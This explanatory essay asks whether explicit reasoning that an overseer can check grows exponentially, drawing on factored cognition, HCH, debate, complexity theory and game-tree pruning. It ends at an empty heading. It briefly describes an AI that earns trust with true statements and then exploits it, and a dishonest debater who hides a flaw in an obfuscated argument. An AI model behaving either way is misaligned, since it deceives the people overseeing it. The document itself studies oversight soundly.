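# Exponential blowup in worst cases and in real judgments

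## The argument that explicit reasoning costs exponentially more

In AI oversight, exponential blowup means that the number of written reasoning steps behind a judgment grows exponentially with the size or depth of the question. The worry starts from the fact that a judgment can be right even when whoever made it has produced no argument for it. For example, a chess master may look at a position and prefer White, or a language model may read a contract and pick out one clause as dangerous, without giving any reasoning.

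A *learned evaluation* is a verdict of this sort, produced by trained human or machine intuition without stated steps. An *explicit reconstruction* reaches the same verdict through written steps, each of which an overseer can check. The overseer is whoever must decide whether to trust or reward the system's output, usually a person or team with limited time. Several proposals for supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors rely on some form of explicit reconstruction. If reconstructing an ordinary judgment takes millions of steps, nobody will read the result, and those proposals face a serious problem. They may still cover most of what overseers need if only specially hard questions take that many steps.

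*Factored Cognition* (2018), a talk from Ought, a non-profit that studied how to automate deliberation, gives one reason for an overseer to want explicit steps even when a system's verdicts are often good. Ordinary training rewards a system for its outputs, while the strategy that produces them stays hidden. Alignment (roughly, whether the system is trying to do what its operators want) depends on that strategy. In a system built from steps that people endorse, a bad outcome would have to result from a chain of endorsed steps. Ought called this a better starting point but far from a guarantee, which seems right, since a long series of individually sensible steps can still lead to a foolish conclusion.

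The other reason is scale. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough to judge how well a system is doing. Waiting years for the economic results would make training very slow. Rewarding a convenient proxy, such as reported user satisfaction, may teach the system to maintain a false appearance of success. Breaking the task into parts that a person can judge seems to avoid both problems. Even where people can judge the whole, cost is an obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions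 of dollars, but having experts read an entire contract to produce one training label is prohibitively expensive.

### The decomposition tree

Suppose an overseer splits a question into q subquestions, splits each of those into q more, and continues to depth d. The result is a *decomposition tree* with q^d leaves. A *leaf judgment* is a step the overseer accepts without expanding further.

Christiano and colleagues sketch such a tree for comparing two public transit designs. The main question splits into usefulness, total cost and possible risks. Usefulness splits into how well each design serves particular groups of riders, how much capacity it offers and how it performs in general. Capacity splits again, into current usage (corrected for measurement problems) and the limits of each proposal at its bottlenecks. Three levels down, an item like "evaluate current transit usage" is still a project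 for an analyst.

If each question has ten subquestions, a tree of depth 6 has a million leaves. At one minute per leaf, judging them all takes about 16,700 hours, a little over eight working years for one person. Someone also has to combine the subanswers for each of the 111,111 questions above the leaves. Each extra level multiplies the number of leaf judgments by ten, so three more levels bring the tree to a billion leaves and the time to more than eight thousand working years. Hiring more people could not plausibly keep up with this growth.

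Partial automation helps less than one might hope. If software makes 90% of the leaf judgments in the depth-6 tree, 100,000 remain, as many as in a tree one level shallower. Ought made the more general point that when the number of actions is exponentially large, only automating entire subtrees makes the work feasible.

The overseer may not have to visit every leaf. The *effective branching factor* is the number r for which the overseer visits about r^d leaves in a tree of depth d. In the full tree, r is 10. If skipping branches reduced r to 3.2, roughly the square root of 10, the overseer would need to judge about a thousand leaves in the depth-6 tree, which would take two working days. The growth would still be exponential in d, but in practice the values of r and d in a given case matter more than that.

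Depth depends on the overseer as well as on the question. Ought's talk gives the example of judging whether two sentences contradict each other. An overseer who knows the language can answer at once, so the whole question is a single leaf. One who doesn't must build up the meaning from parts, for instance by computing the meaning of a sentence from all possible pairs of its sub-phrases, which Ought expected to be intractable. Anyone who claims that a judgment has an exponential reconstruction should therefore say which leaf judgments they are allowing.

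### Factored cognition, HCH and debate

Factored cognition is the question of whether people can break complex thinking into relatively small, meaningful pieces. In Ought's set-up, a person receives a question in a workspace and can write notes, reply, or ask subquestions, which go to other people with their own workspaces. Each person might have fifteen minutes and sees only the question, the notes and the answers. A budget limits the size of the tree. Any algorithm can run in such a system, so a failure would mean that the participants could not build the right program from short tasks. Ought expected trouble with a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, because a normal reader would by then have solved dozens of easier ones and learned concepts that nobody can learn in fifteen minutes.

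HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of this process. A human answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how she would respond to a question. The imitated human has the same kind of machine, and so on without end. Paul Christiano, who proposed HCH, considered it the best precisely specified model of a person's enlightened judgment then available, but also a pretty problematic one. Nobody can run HCH, since even a tree in which each human consults only two others, cut off at depth 99, contains about 10^30 humans.

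Iterated amplification is a training method that aims to approximate such a tree without building it. A human answers a question by coordinating several copies of the current model, the model learns to predict the answers of this combined system, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. If every round of imitation were perfect, 99 rounds would replace the 10^30 humans. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-coded procedure took the human's place, and none of its decompositions would have been efficient if run directly as a recursive algorithm. The models still learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

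So an explicit process that needs a lot of computation can train an implicit one that needs little, at least where the decompositions are algorithmic. The paper acknowledges that its experiments leave open whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. Ought could accept the exponential blowup because it never planned to run the tree directly. Training discards the decomposition, though, and the final model may treat the problem holistically, using heuristics that appear nowhere in the tree. Christiano and colleagues count this as a strength, since solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient. But it is awkward for an overseer who wanted explicit steps, because the result is another learned evaluation. A reader of Ought's talk complained that this was circular, and Ought later partly conceded the difficulty, saying that the trained network would copy only the tree's questions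 and answers, and that people would need tools for looking inside it to verify that the copy was faithful.

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei have both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements until a human picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The method rests on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. They follow one line of objection until one side has no answer, without ever listing everything relevant to the choice. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares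 this narrowing to factored cognition, where a person also works down to claims of manageable size. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes much the same goal for debate, an accurate training signal on questions too hard for humans to judge directly.

Irving and colleagues accept that the reason for a correct answer may be the exponentially large tree of all possible arguments, but they hold that a single path through the tree is evidence about the whole if strong opponents choose it. Their clearest example is counting the primes below 2^n. With n = 30, there are about a billion numbers to test. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong. Bob names a half that he disputes, Alice splits it again, and after thirty rounds they disagree about one number.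 Apart from some addition and subtraction, the judge only has to test that number for primality.

Alice and Bob, however, have to know the right counts at every level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a limitation of the original framework, which assumed that the honest side could simulate an exponential number of steps. Their own protocols require only a polynomial number of steps, bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. They also require that the debaters be able to write out reasoning, possibly very long, that careful human analysis could in principle have checked. This kind of debate makes a long reconstruction easy to check, but it doesn't supply one where none of feasible length exists.

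### Ramanujan and the size of the blowup

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) has a reputation for reaching deep results in sudden flashes. Alex Zhu, writing on an online forum about AI alignment, used him as a test case for HCH. Christiano hoped that HCH would be *universal*, meaning at least as well informed as any computation of limited size. A program that reasoned like Ramanujan is a computation, so HCH would have to match it. Zhu granted that explicit steps are good enough for verifying Ramanujan's theorems, and mathematicians have verified most of them. But he saw no reason to think that explicit steps could replicate the intuitions that had produced the theorems.

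Christiano had assumed that if HCH could simulate a computation with budget N, then HCH with budget kN, for some small factor k, would have all the worthwhile knowledge contained in that computation. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on alignment, doubted this. He supposed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, work out why it succeeded, and then reproduce its kind of reasoning. That might mean untangling opaque, convoluted algorithms and developing new theory to explain them. He thought the required budget could easily grow faster than linearly in N, perhaps faster than any polynomial.

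These positions differ greatly. For a computation of a million steps, a blowup of k = 10 gives ten million, while quadratic growth gives a trillion. Super-polynomial growth, the most pessimistic of Dai's possibilities, eventually exceeds every fixed power of N (exponential growth is one example, but there are milder ones). Neither Christiano nor Dai offered a proof or a measured case. Christiano was stating a working assumption, and Dai was guessing how hard it is to understand an unfamiliar algorithm.

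Another participant in the discussion suggested to Dai that, in one application, the overseer could fall back on labelling as problematic any computation it failed to understand within kN steps. This limits the number of steps by definition, but it also discards any useful computations that receive the label. If most learned evaluations receive it, the overseer has very little left to use.

A reply to Dai in a related discussion shifted the question to when an intuition's track record is enough to justify relying on it. A universal reasoner may use an intuition simply because it works. If Ramanujan's hunches have kept turning out true, that record supports the next one, and nobody has to unpack it. The record is not enough when the process behind the hunches contains something the record cannot reveal. The reply's example is a process that makes true statements to earn trust and later exploits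 that trust. The overseer needs to know what is going on inside such a process, because even a perfect record would not rule out betrayal.

Ramanujan's insights may have been less mysterious than they seem. In one of the best-known stories, he was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, in which the numbers on the two sides of house x have equal sums. He said he knew as soon as he heard it that the answer was a continued fraction. The formula for triangular numbers turns the puzzle into x² = n(n+1)/2. Multiplying by eight and rearranging gives (2n+1)² − 8x² = 1, an instance of Pell's equation, which is normally solved with continued fractions. For a street of between 50 and 500 houses, the answer is house 204 of 288. A participant in the forum discussion estimated that an experienced mathematician could see the reduction within a minute. The taxicab number 1729, the smallest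 that is a sum of two positive cubes in two different ways, was in Ramanujan's notebooks before he came to Cambridge. Bruce Berndt, who worked through the proofs of the 3,542 theorems in the early notebooks, was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step.

The case is therefore weaker evidence for irreducible intuition than it first appears, and in the street puzzle the explicit reconstruction takes only a few lines. Those lines rely on concepts that took years to learn, which is Ought's textbook problem again. They are also easy to follow only because somebody has already picked the right ones. Finding a reconstruction is separate work from checking it, so we can infer little from a short proof about how long the search for it would have been.

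### Five premises

The blowup argument starts from the claim that a learned evaluation takes account of a great many considerations at once. To write it out, one must split the question into a tree of subquestions until the overseer accepts every leaf. The number of leaves is exponential in the tree's depth, so an overseer who insists on explicit steps must either give up on most judgments or accept them on faith. This argument relies on five premises.

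1. Worst-case theorems describe the judgment at hand. Complexity theory usually grades a class of problems by its hardest instances, and the argument applies that grade to one particular contract or transit plan. Irving and colleagues link debate to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, but they call the link an analogy only.

2. Every branch must be followed. The effective branching factor then equals the full q. Game-playing programs already depart from this with alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot change the result.

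3. All parts of the question bear on each other. Twenty yes-or-no considerations that all interact have 2^20 joint settings, about a million. If they fall into four separate groups of five, there are 4 × 32 = 128 settings to examine.

4. No result can be reused. Ought planned from the start to store each human action and repeat it whenever the same context came up again. If the million leaves of the depth-6 tree contained only 5,000 distinct questions, a lookup table would reduce eight working years to about two weeks.

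5. Trust needs the full expansion. Debate is a bet against this premise, since its judge sees one path through the tree. The bet can fail, notably when a dishonest debater offers an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can locate the flawed step.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If any one fails for a given judgment, the count of q^d leaves no longer shows that the overseer must take q^d steps, and the actual number is an open question. Reconstruction may still take many steps, and some premises matter more than others. A judgment may be hard without being a worst case, and skipping branches may only lower the base of the exponential, which allows some extra depth but leaves the growth exponential. The following sections test the premises in this order.

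## What worst-case hardness results say about a single judgment

The first premise takes a result about a whole class of problems and applies it to one contract or transit plan. Usually the result is NP-hardness. In complexity theory a problem is an infinite family of questions, called instances, and each instance has a size n. The standard example is 3-SAT. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, describe it as a puzzle about n switches, each of them either on or off. The puzzle comes with a list of rules, and no rule involves more than three switches. One rule might demand, for instance, that switch 1 be on, switch 2 be off or switch 3 be on, with any one of these being enough. The question is whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules. (ETH, the hypothesis in their title, comes up below.)

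### What NP-hardness asserts

A problem is in the class NP if anyone given a correct solution can check it in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because a person can check a proposed setting by going through the rules one at a time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would solve every problem in NP quickly. Most complexity theorists think no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

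If P ≠ NP, then for every correct 3-SAT algorithm and every polynomial p, there are infinitely many sizes n at which some instance takes the algorithm more than p(n) steps. These slow instances may be rare, and they may differ between algorithms, so an instance that is slow for one may be easy for another. P ≠ NP also implies nothing about how long instances of any fixed size take. With 20 true-or-false variables, there are about a million possible settings, and a laptop can try them all in less than a second whether or not P = NP.

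In worst-case complexity theory, calling a single yes-or-no question "hard" means almost nothing, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly in one step. This doesn't help an overseer, who doesn't know which program is right. She wants to know the length of the shortest argument she would accept. Each question has a definite shortest length, but NP-hardness results don't specify it.

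Even when a problem in NP is hard to solve, every "yes" answer has a short justification. If a model's output says that a contract contains a loophole, and a lawyer would recognise the loophole on seeing it, the output can identify the loophole so that the lawyer need not repeat the search. It is harder to justify the claim that a contract contains no loophole. Most theorists believe that "no" answers to NP-hard problems have no short proofs in general, although this too is unproved, and many individual "no" answers have very short ones.

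A chain of rules used by Dias and Lima shows that a hard family of problems can have easy members. The rules are "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off", "switch 2 is on or switch 3 is off", and so on down the line. In general, counting the settings that obey every rule is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. But a short argument gives the count for this chain. Once a switch is off, all the later ones must be off too, so any switches that are on come before those that are off. This leaves exactly n + 1 good settings for n switches. With 100 switches, there are 101 good settings among roughly 10^30.

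A proof that contract review is NP-hard would show how to translate any switch puzzle into a contract. The resulting contracts would presumably look like wiring diagrams written in legal prose, and the proof would give no reason to think that a lease or a supply agreement is like them. The worst case does matter when an overseer needs a guarantee covering every possible input, or when the system being overseen can choose the inputs, since a dishonest system might deliberately look for hard ones.

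### Typical instances and cryptography

If the worst case is the wrong thing to look at, one can look at typical instances instead. A problem is hard on average, for a given way of drawing instances at random, if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of them. This is stronger than worst-case hardness, and nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP, so as far as anyone knows, P ≠ NP could be true while every problem in NP is easy on typical instances.

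Cryptography needs the stronger property because users draw their keys at random, and nearly all of those keys have to be safe. In the RSA cryptosystem, the user picks two large random primes and publishes their product. The user therefore knows the factors without having to search for them, but anyone else who can factor the product can read the messages. Many whole numbers are easy to split (half of them are even), but cryptographers believe that products of two large random primes are nearly always hard to factor. Decades of failed attempts support this belief, but no one has proved it.

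So typical instances can be hard, and an overseer can't dismiss the blowup argument merely by saying that real questions are not worst cases. How hard real questions are depends on where they come from. Cipher designers try to remove every regularity that an outsider could exploit, while people who draft a contract generally want a court to be able to follow it. A program with a deliberately hidden back door is somewhere in between, and closer to the cipher than most things an overseer reads are.

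"Typical" also means little until someone specifies where the instances come from. A common benchmark for 3-SAT programs uses random puzzles with about 4.26 rules per switch, the density at which such puzzles go from almost always solvable to almost never solvable. Industrial puzzles are not random in this way. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, said in an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that people solve satisfiability problems all the time in practice, regardless of the worst case.

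### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, but it would not by itself imply that 3-SAT takes exponential time, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. The claim of exponential time usually rests on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is some fixed δ > 0 such that 3-SAT with n switches needs about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, roughly as many as trying every setting of a fixed fraction of the switches. Hundreds of papers have used ETH to derive lower bounds for other problems.

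On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had proved ETH false. The preprint gives an algorithm that decides satisfiability, and even counts the good settings, for rules of any fixed maximum length. Its running time for n switches and m rules is a polynomial in n + m, multiplied by

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant that the preprint doesn't state. The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, though very slowly. It therefore drops below δn eventually for every fixed δ, which is enough to refute ETH.

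Dias and Lima explain one of the preprint's two methods with a small example. It has three switches and the rules "1 or 2" and "2 or 3", which five of the eight settings satisfy. Because the rules share switch 2, one can't count each rule's settings separately and multiply. The algorithm introduces a variable T and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3. The scores of all settings now add up to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule no longer involves switch 2, so the two rules can be counted separately, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Since the total follows a straight line, its value and slope at T = 1 determine its value at T = 0, which is the true count of 5. For large puzzles the line becomes a curve of high degree, and working out its slopes takes a lot of computation. The preprint's best bound comes from a different method, in an appendix,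 but the example shows how an algorithm can exactly answer a question whose parts depend on each other by solving related questions whose parts are independent.

OpenAI also had the result checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the company dates the proof to 16 October and the Lean check to the next day. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, notes that the version checked in Lean has a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic released its own paper with a subexponential algorithm, dated 26 October. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted proofs that aim for simplicity rather than the best possible bound.

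Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to organise an independent review. Enter.co reports that they warned against treating their participation as certification and asked OpenAI for all the raw data, which the company agreed to publish. The review was still under way when the news article *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* appeared on 7 November 2026.

The post on Computational Complexity already treats ETH as refuted, though its author had not verified the proof. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) call it false in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Others are more careful. Dias and Lima assume the preprint's proofs are correct without assessing them, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the results as claims. A Lean check makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, and together with a second paper from a rival company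 it makes the refutation very probable. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means.

If the refutation holds, it invalidates surprisingly little of the older theory. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they show is equivalent to a weaker version of ETH. In this version, 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithm is too slow to contradict this version, and many lower bounds derived from ETH still hold with a slightly smaller exponent.

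The refutation also doesn't extend to every similar-looking problem. *Monotone Local Search* mentions problems whose solution must form a connected network. The natural way to express connectedness as a switch puzzle needs on the order of n log n switches. Replacing n with n log n makes the new exponent roughly n · √(log n) · log log n, which is larger than n, so the algorithm gives no improvement.

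The episode should lower one's confidence in arguments of the form "nobody knows a better way, so the problem takes exponential time". ETH had gone unrefuted for more than 25 years. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites a preprint of 28 October that builds on the two refutations to attack the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which much modern encryption relies. If both results hold, that problem also has a subexponential algorithm, so beliefs about average-case hardness could be overturned too.

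### Subexponential and feasible

None of this makes any actual puzzle easier to solve. The words "polynomial", "subexponential" and "exponential" describe how the number of steps grows as n increases without limit, and they can be a poor guide to how many steps a given size requires. The table below gives approximate numbers of steps, with logarithms to base 2.

| Number of steps | Type of growth | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
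|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 | polynomial | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^12 |
| n^100 | polynomial | 10^200 | 10^300 | 10^400 |
| 2^(n/log n) | subexponential | 34,000 | 10^30 | 10^226 |
| 2^(n/100) | exponential | 2 | 1,024 | 10^30 |
| 2^n | exponential | 10^30 | 10^301 | 10^3010 |

An algorithm that takes 2^(n/log n) steps, which is subexponential, is fast at n = 100 but infeasible at n = 1,000, where it takes about 2^100, or 10^30, steps. A computer that does a billion steps per second would need about 30 trillion years to finish. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/100) steps, which is exponential, is fast at both sizes. ETH could therefore be true with a δ so small that puzzles with thousands of switches are still easy.

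OpenAI's bound shrinks far more slowly relative to 2^n than the one in the table. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, as in the preprint, the exponent for n = 1,000 falls from 1,000 to about 735. Even for n = 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, the exponent is only about 2.6 times smaller than n. A larger C makes the bound much weaker. Dias and Lima calculate that with C = 2 the general bound beats trying every setting only above about 10^32 switches, and with C = 3 only above about 10^126.

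They also traced the constants in the proof for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch. The guaranteed running time for these stays above 2^n until the combined number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the puzzle too large for any computer to write down. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, reaches a similar conclusion about the other paper. In a simplified cost model, a class of methods that includes that paper's main recursion gives no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches. OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements "will require significant further research", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

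Another result from Dias and Lima bears directly on the first premise. They analysed one form of the dial method on the earlier chain of rules, where it is easy to see that n + 1 settings are good. Under their way of counting steps, the number of steps still grows faster than any polynomial. The question can be answered in two sentences, so the difficulty comes from the method. Similarly, a decomposition tree with a million leaves shows that one way of breaking up a judgment takes a lot of work, and there may be another that takes much less.

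### From machine steps to human-checkable steps

NP-hardness also can't explain why a learned evaluation takes little computation while reconstructing it takes much more. If questions about real contracts were intractable, a trained network would get them wrong too, because it can do only a limited amount of arithmetic per answer. Where a network is reliably right, its computation is a feasible route to the answer. The network does have the advantage of weights that store the results of a long training run. Even so, the blowup argument has to be about the work of turning the network's steps into steps a person can check.

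Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, who worked together on the debate protocols described earlier, argue that this blowup can't be exponential. Their argument rests on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which claims that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can simulate any physically possible computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. AI systems and human judgment both perform computations, so if a system needs t steps, some version made of human-checkable steps needs at most a fixed power of t. Quantum computers may violate the thesis, but that exception doesn't apply to trained networks, which run on ordinary chips.

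Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that if the polynomial is something like n^100, the human-checkable version is as far out of reach as if the growth were exponential. In the table above, n^100 exceeds 2^n at n = 100. They mention heuristics learned from an entire training set as a case where the two lengths might differ this much.

High powers can arise naturally from nesting. Suppose an AI system answers a question in t steps, each of those expands into t simpler steps, and this happens k times before a person can check the result. The full expansion has about t^k steps. With t = 100, that means a million steps for k = 3 and a trillion for k = 6. This is the same decomposition tree as before, with t branches at each node and depth k. Its size is polynomial in t if k is fixed, but exponential in k if t is fixed, so calling it "only polynomial" doesn't tell us how large it is unless we also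 know how deep the nesting goes.

A network with ten billion weights performs roughly twenty billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word that it processes. A person could check any one of these operations, but checking all of them for a single word, at one per second without a break, would take more than 600 years, even though there is no exponential blowup. The completed check would confirm that the network computed the verdict "dangerous clause", but it wouldn't show whether the clause was dangerous.

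The Church-Turing argument therefore rules out the claim that some machine judgments have no human-checkable version at all. It is a weaker answer to Wei Dai's worry that an overseer would have to understand why a method works before relying on it, because a person can simulate a procedure without understanding it. Mathematicians notice this difference even with short, fully checked proofs. According to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*, Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to find the refutation of ETH and explain the thinking behind it.

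### Intractability arguments about minds and machine learning

Cognitive scientists have long debated what such results imply for minds. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij argued that a theory of the mind should not have people computing functions that no feasible procedure can compute. For example, a theory might hold that people always settle on the most coherent set of beliefs, but finding that set is NP-hard on a standard definition of coherence. If P ≠ NP and brains have ordinary computational limits, the theory can't be right for all inputs. Van Rooij proposed narrowing such a theory to inputs where the quantity that makes the problem hard stays small, so that the computation remains feasible.

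Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to machine learning in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagined an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and sample human behaviour in different situations. She must find a program, within a given length limit, that behaves in a human-like way noticeably more often than chance would. They proved this task intractable by translating a known hard problem into it. That problem is to decide, from labelled examples, whether some short program predicts the labels perfectly or every short program does hardly better than guessing. They concluded that nobody can feasibly produce human-like cognition by learning from data, and that existing systems are at best decoys.

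Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It allows the examples to come from any distribution, while human behaviour follows a particular, highly structured one. Repairing the proof would require a definition of "human-like" precise enough to show that this distribution contains the hard cases. The repair would also have to account for any actual learning system's preference for some kinds of solution over others, which may suit the data.

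Guerzhoy is right that proving no method can learn from every distribution doesn't show that no method can learn from this one. The first premise of the blowup argument makes the same mistaken inference from the worst case to a particular case. But Guerzhoy's reply doesn't establish that learning human-like behaviour is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly ask what structure makes learning easier, since nobody has described it well enough to prove that learning is tractable. A system can still exploit structure that nobody has described. If it does well on fresh examples of a task, that is direct evidence that those examples are easier than the worst case, though the evidence only covers examples of the kind tested.

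Van Rooij's earlier argument about minds is stronger because it uses a general result to challenge a general claim. Worst-case theorems likewise give overseers good reason to doubt a promise that every correct verdict of an AI system will have a justification short enough to read. But they don't give overseers a reason to doubt that a verdict about a particular lease has one.

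## Pruning: how many branches must be followed

The second premise of the blowup argument is that an overseer has to follow every branch of the decomposition tree. Games are a good test of this premise because researchers have counted how many branches game-playing programs need. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a tree covering the next eight moves (four by each side) has 35^8 leaves, or about 2.25 trillion. In the best case, a program can get the same answer by examining about three million of them.

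### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Game programs traditionally choose moves by a rule called minimax. Suppose high scores are good for White and low scores are good for Black. The program scores the positions at the leaves and works back to the root. Where White is to move, it takes the highest score among the next positions, and where Black is to move, it takes the lowest. The score at the root is what White gets if both sides play their best.

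*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) uses a game tree with eight leaves as an example. White chooses move A or B, Black replies, and White moves again.

| White's move | Black's reply | Scores White can then reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5 or 4 |
| A | A2 | 6 or 1 |
| B | B1 | 9 or 7 |
| B | B2 | 3 or 2 |

White would take the 5 after A1 and the 6 after A2, so Black prefers A1, and move A is worth 5. White would take the 9 after B1 and the 3 after B2, so Black prefers B2, and move B is worth 3, so White should play A. This calculation used all eight leaves.

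Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer while examining fewer leaves. Going down the table, the program examines 5 and 4 and finds that Black can limit White to 5 after move A. The first leaf under A2 is 6, so White could get at least 6 there and Black would never choose A2 over A1. A is therefore worth 5 whatever the other leaf under A2 is, and the program skips that leaf. It then examines the four leaves under B, finds that B is worth only 3, and finishes after seven leaves.

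A different search order would have let the program skip more leaves. If it examines B2 before B1, it finds that Black can hold White to 3 after move B. White can already get 5 from move A, so nothing under B1 can make B the better move. The program skips both leaves under B1 and finishes after examining five. If it tries the worse option first at every step, it has to examine all eight.

Alpha is the score that White has already secured, and beta is the score to which Black can already hold White. The program drops a branch once alpha reaches beta. Baudet (1977), in *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, explains that these bounds can also remove branches several levels down. He cites Moore and Knuth's proof in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning* (1975) that the score at the root always equals the minimax score. This guarantee doesn't cover positions inside the tree.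 The five-leaf search shows that B is worth at most 3, which is enough to reject it, but finding B's exact value would require going back to look at B1.

### How many leaves remain

Moore and Knuth also found the smallest number of leaves that can settle the score of a tree with q moves in every position and depth d. It is

q^⌈d/2⌉ + q^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets round d/2 up in the first term and down in the second. Alpha-beta pruning reaches this minimum if it always tries the best move first.

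The formula has two terms because the program must show both that White can get at least a certain score and that Black can prevent anything higher. To show what White can get, it needs one good move for White in each position but must cover every reply by Black. In Marsland's tree, this takes two leaves, the 5 and the 6. To show what Black can prevent, it needs one good reply for Black in each position but must cover every move by White, which takes four leaves, the 5, 4, 3 and 2. The 5 appears in both lists, so the total is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5.

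For chess with q = 35 and d = 8, the minimum is 2 × 35^4 − 1, or 3,001,249 leaves. For the earlier tree with ten branches and depth 6, it is 1,999. At one minute per leaf, an overseer could judge those 1,999 leaves in about 33 hours, while the full tree would take about 16,700 hours.

Pruning halves the exponent, so the same amount of work reaches about twice as deep. At depth 16, the smallest possible pruned chess tree has about 4.5 trillion leaves, twice as many as the full tree at depth 8. In a uniform tree whose leaf scores are unrelated, no search can examine fewer leaves than this minimum, because each one is needed to prove what White or Black can guarantee.

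If the moves come in random order, the saving is smaller. Baudet showed that the effective branching factor then grows like q/ln q, where q is the number of moves per position, assuming that the leaf scores are random and independent. Judea Pearl, in *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, derived the exact value, x/(1 − x), where x is the positive solution of x^q + x = 1. For q up to 1,000, this is close to 0.925 × q^0.747. With 35 moves per position, the effective branching factor is about 13.

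| Order of moves (q = 35) | Effective branching factor | Leaves at depth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 35 | 2.25 trillion |
| Random order | about 13 | on the order of a billion |
| Best move first | about 6 | 3,001,249 |

Pearl also cites an earlier result of his that is more encouraging for yes-or-no leaf judgments. If the leaves can take only a limited set of values, the effective branching factor is almost always the square root of q even in random order, which is as low as with perfect ordering. But this result also assumes random, independent leaves, which real questions don't have.

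All these savings depend on how a game combines its branches. One good reply is enough to refute a move, no matter how many other replies there are. Some of an overseer's questions have the same structure. For example, a contract clause is safe if the client has an adequate response to each way the other side might use it. The overseer needs to find only one such response for each use, and can reject the clause after finding a single use that has none.

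Other questions are answered by adding up their parts. Nobody can find the total cost of a transit system by looking at one large item, though someone comparing two designs can stop once the remaining items are too small to change the ranking. Still other questions involve more than two interests, such as how a design serves several groups of riders. *Multi-player alpha-beta pruning* (Korf, 1991) found that in games with more than two players, pruning doesn't reduce the effective branching factor in the average case. An overseer may still be able to sample the branches if no single error would overturn the conclusion, but she can't rule any of them out in advance.

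### Where good ordering comes from

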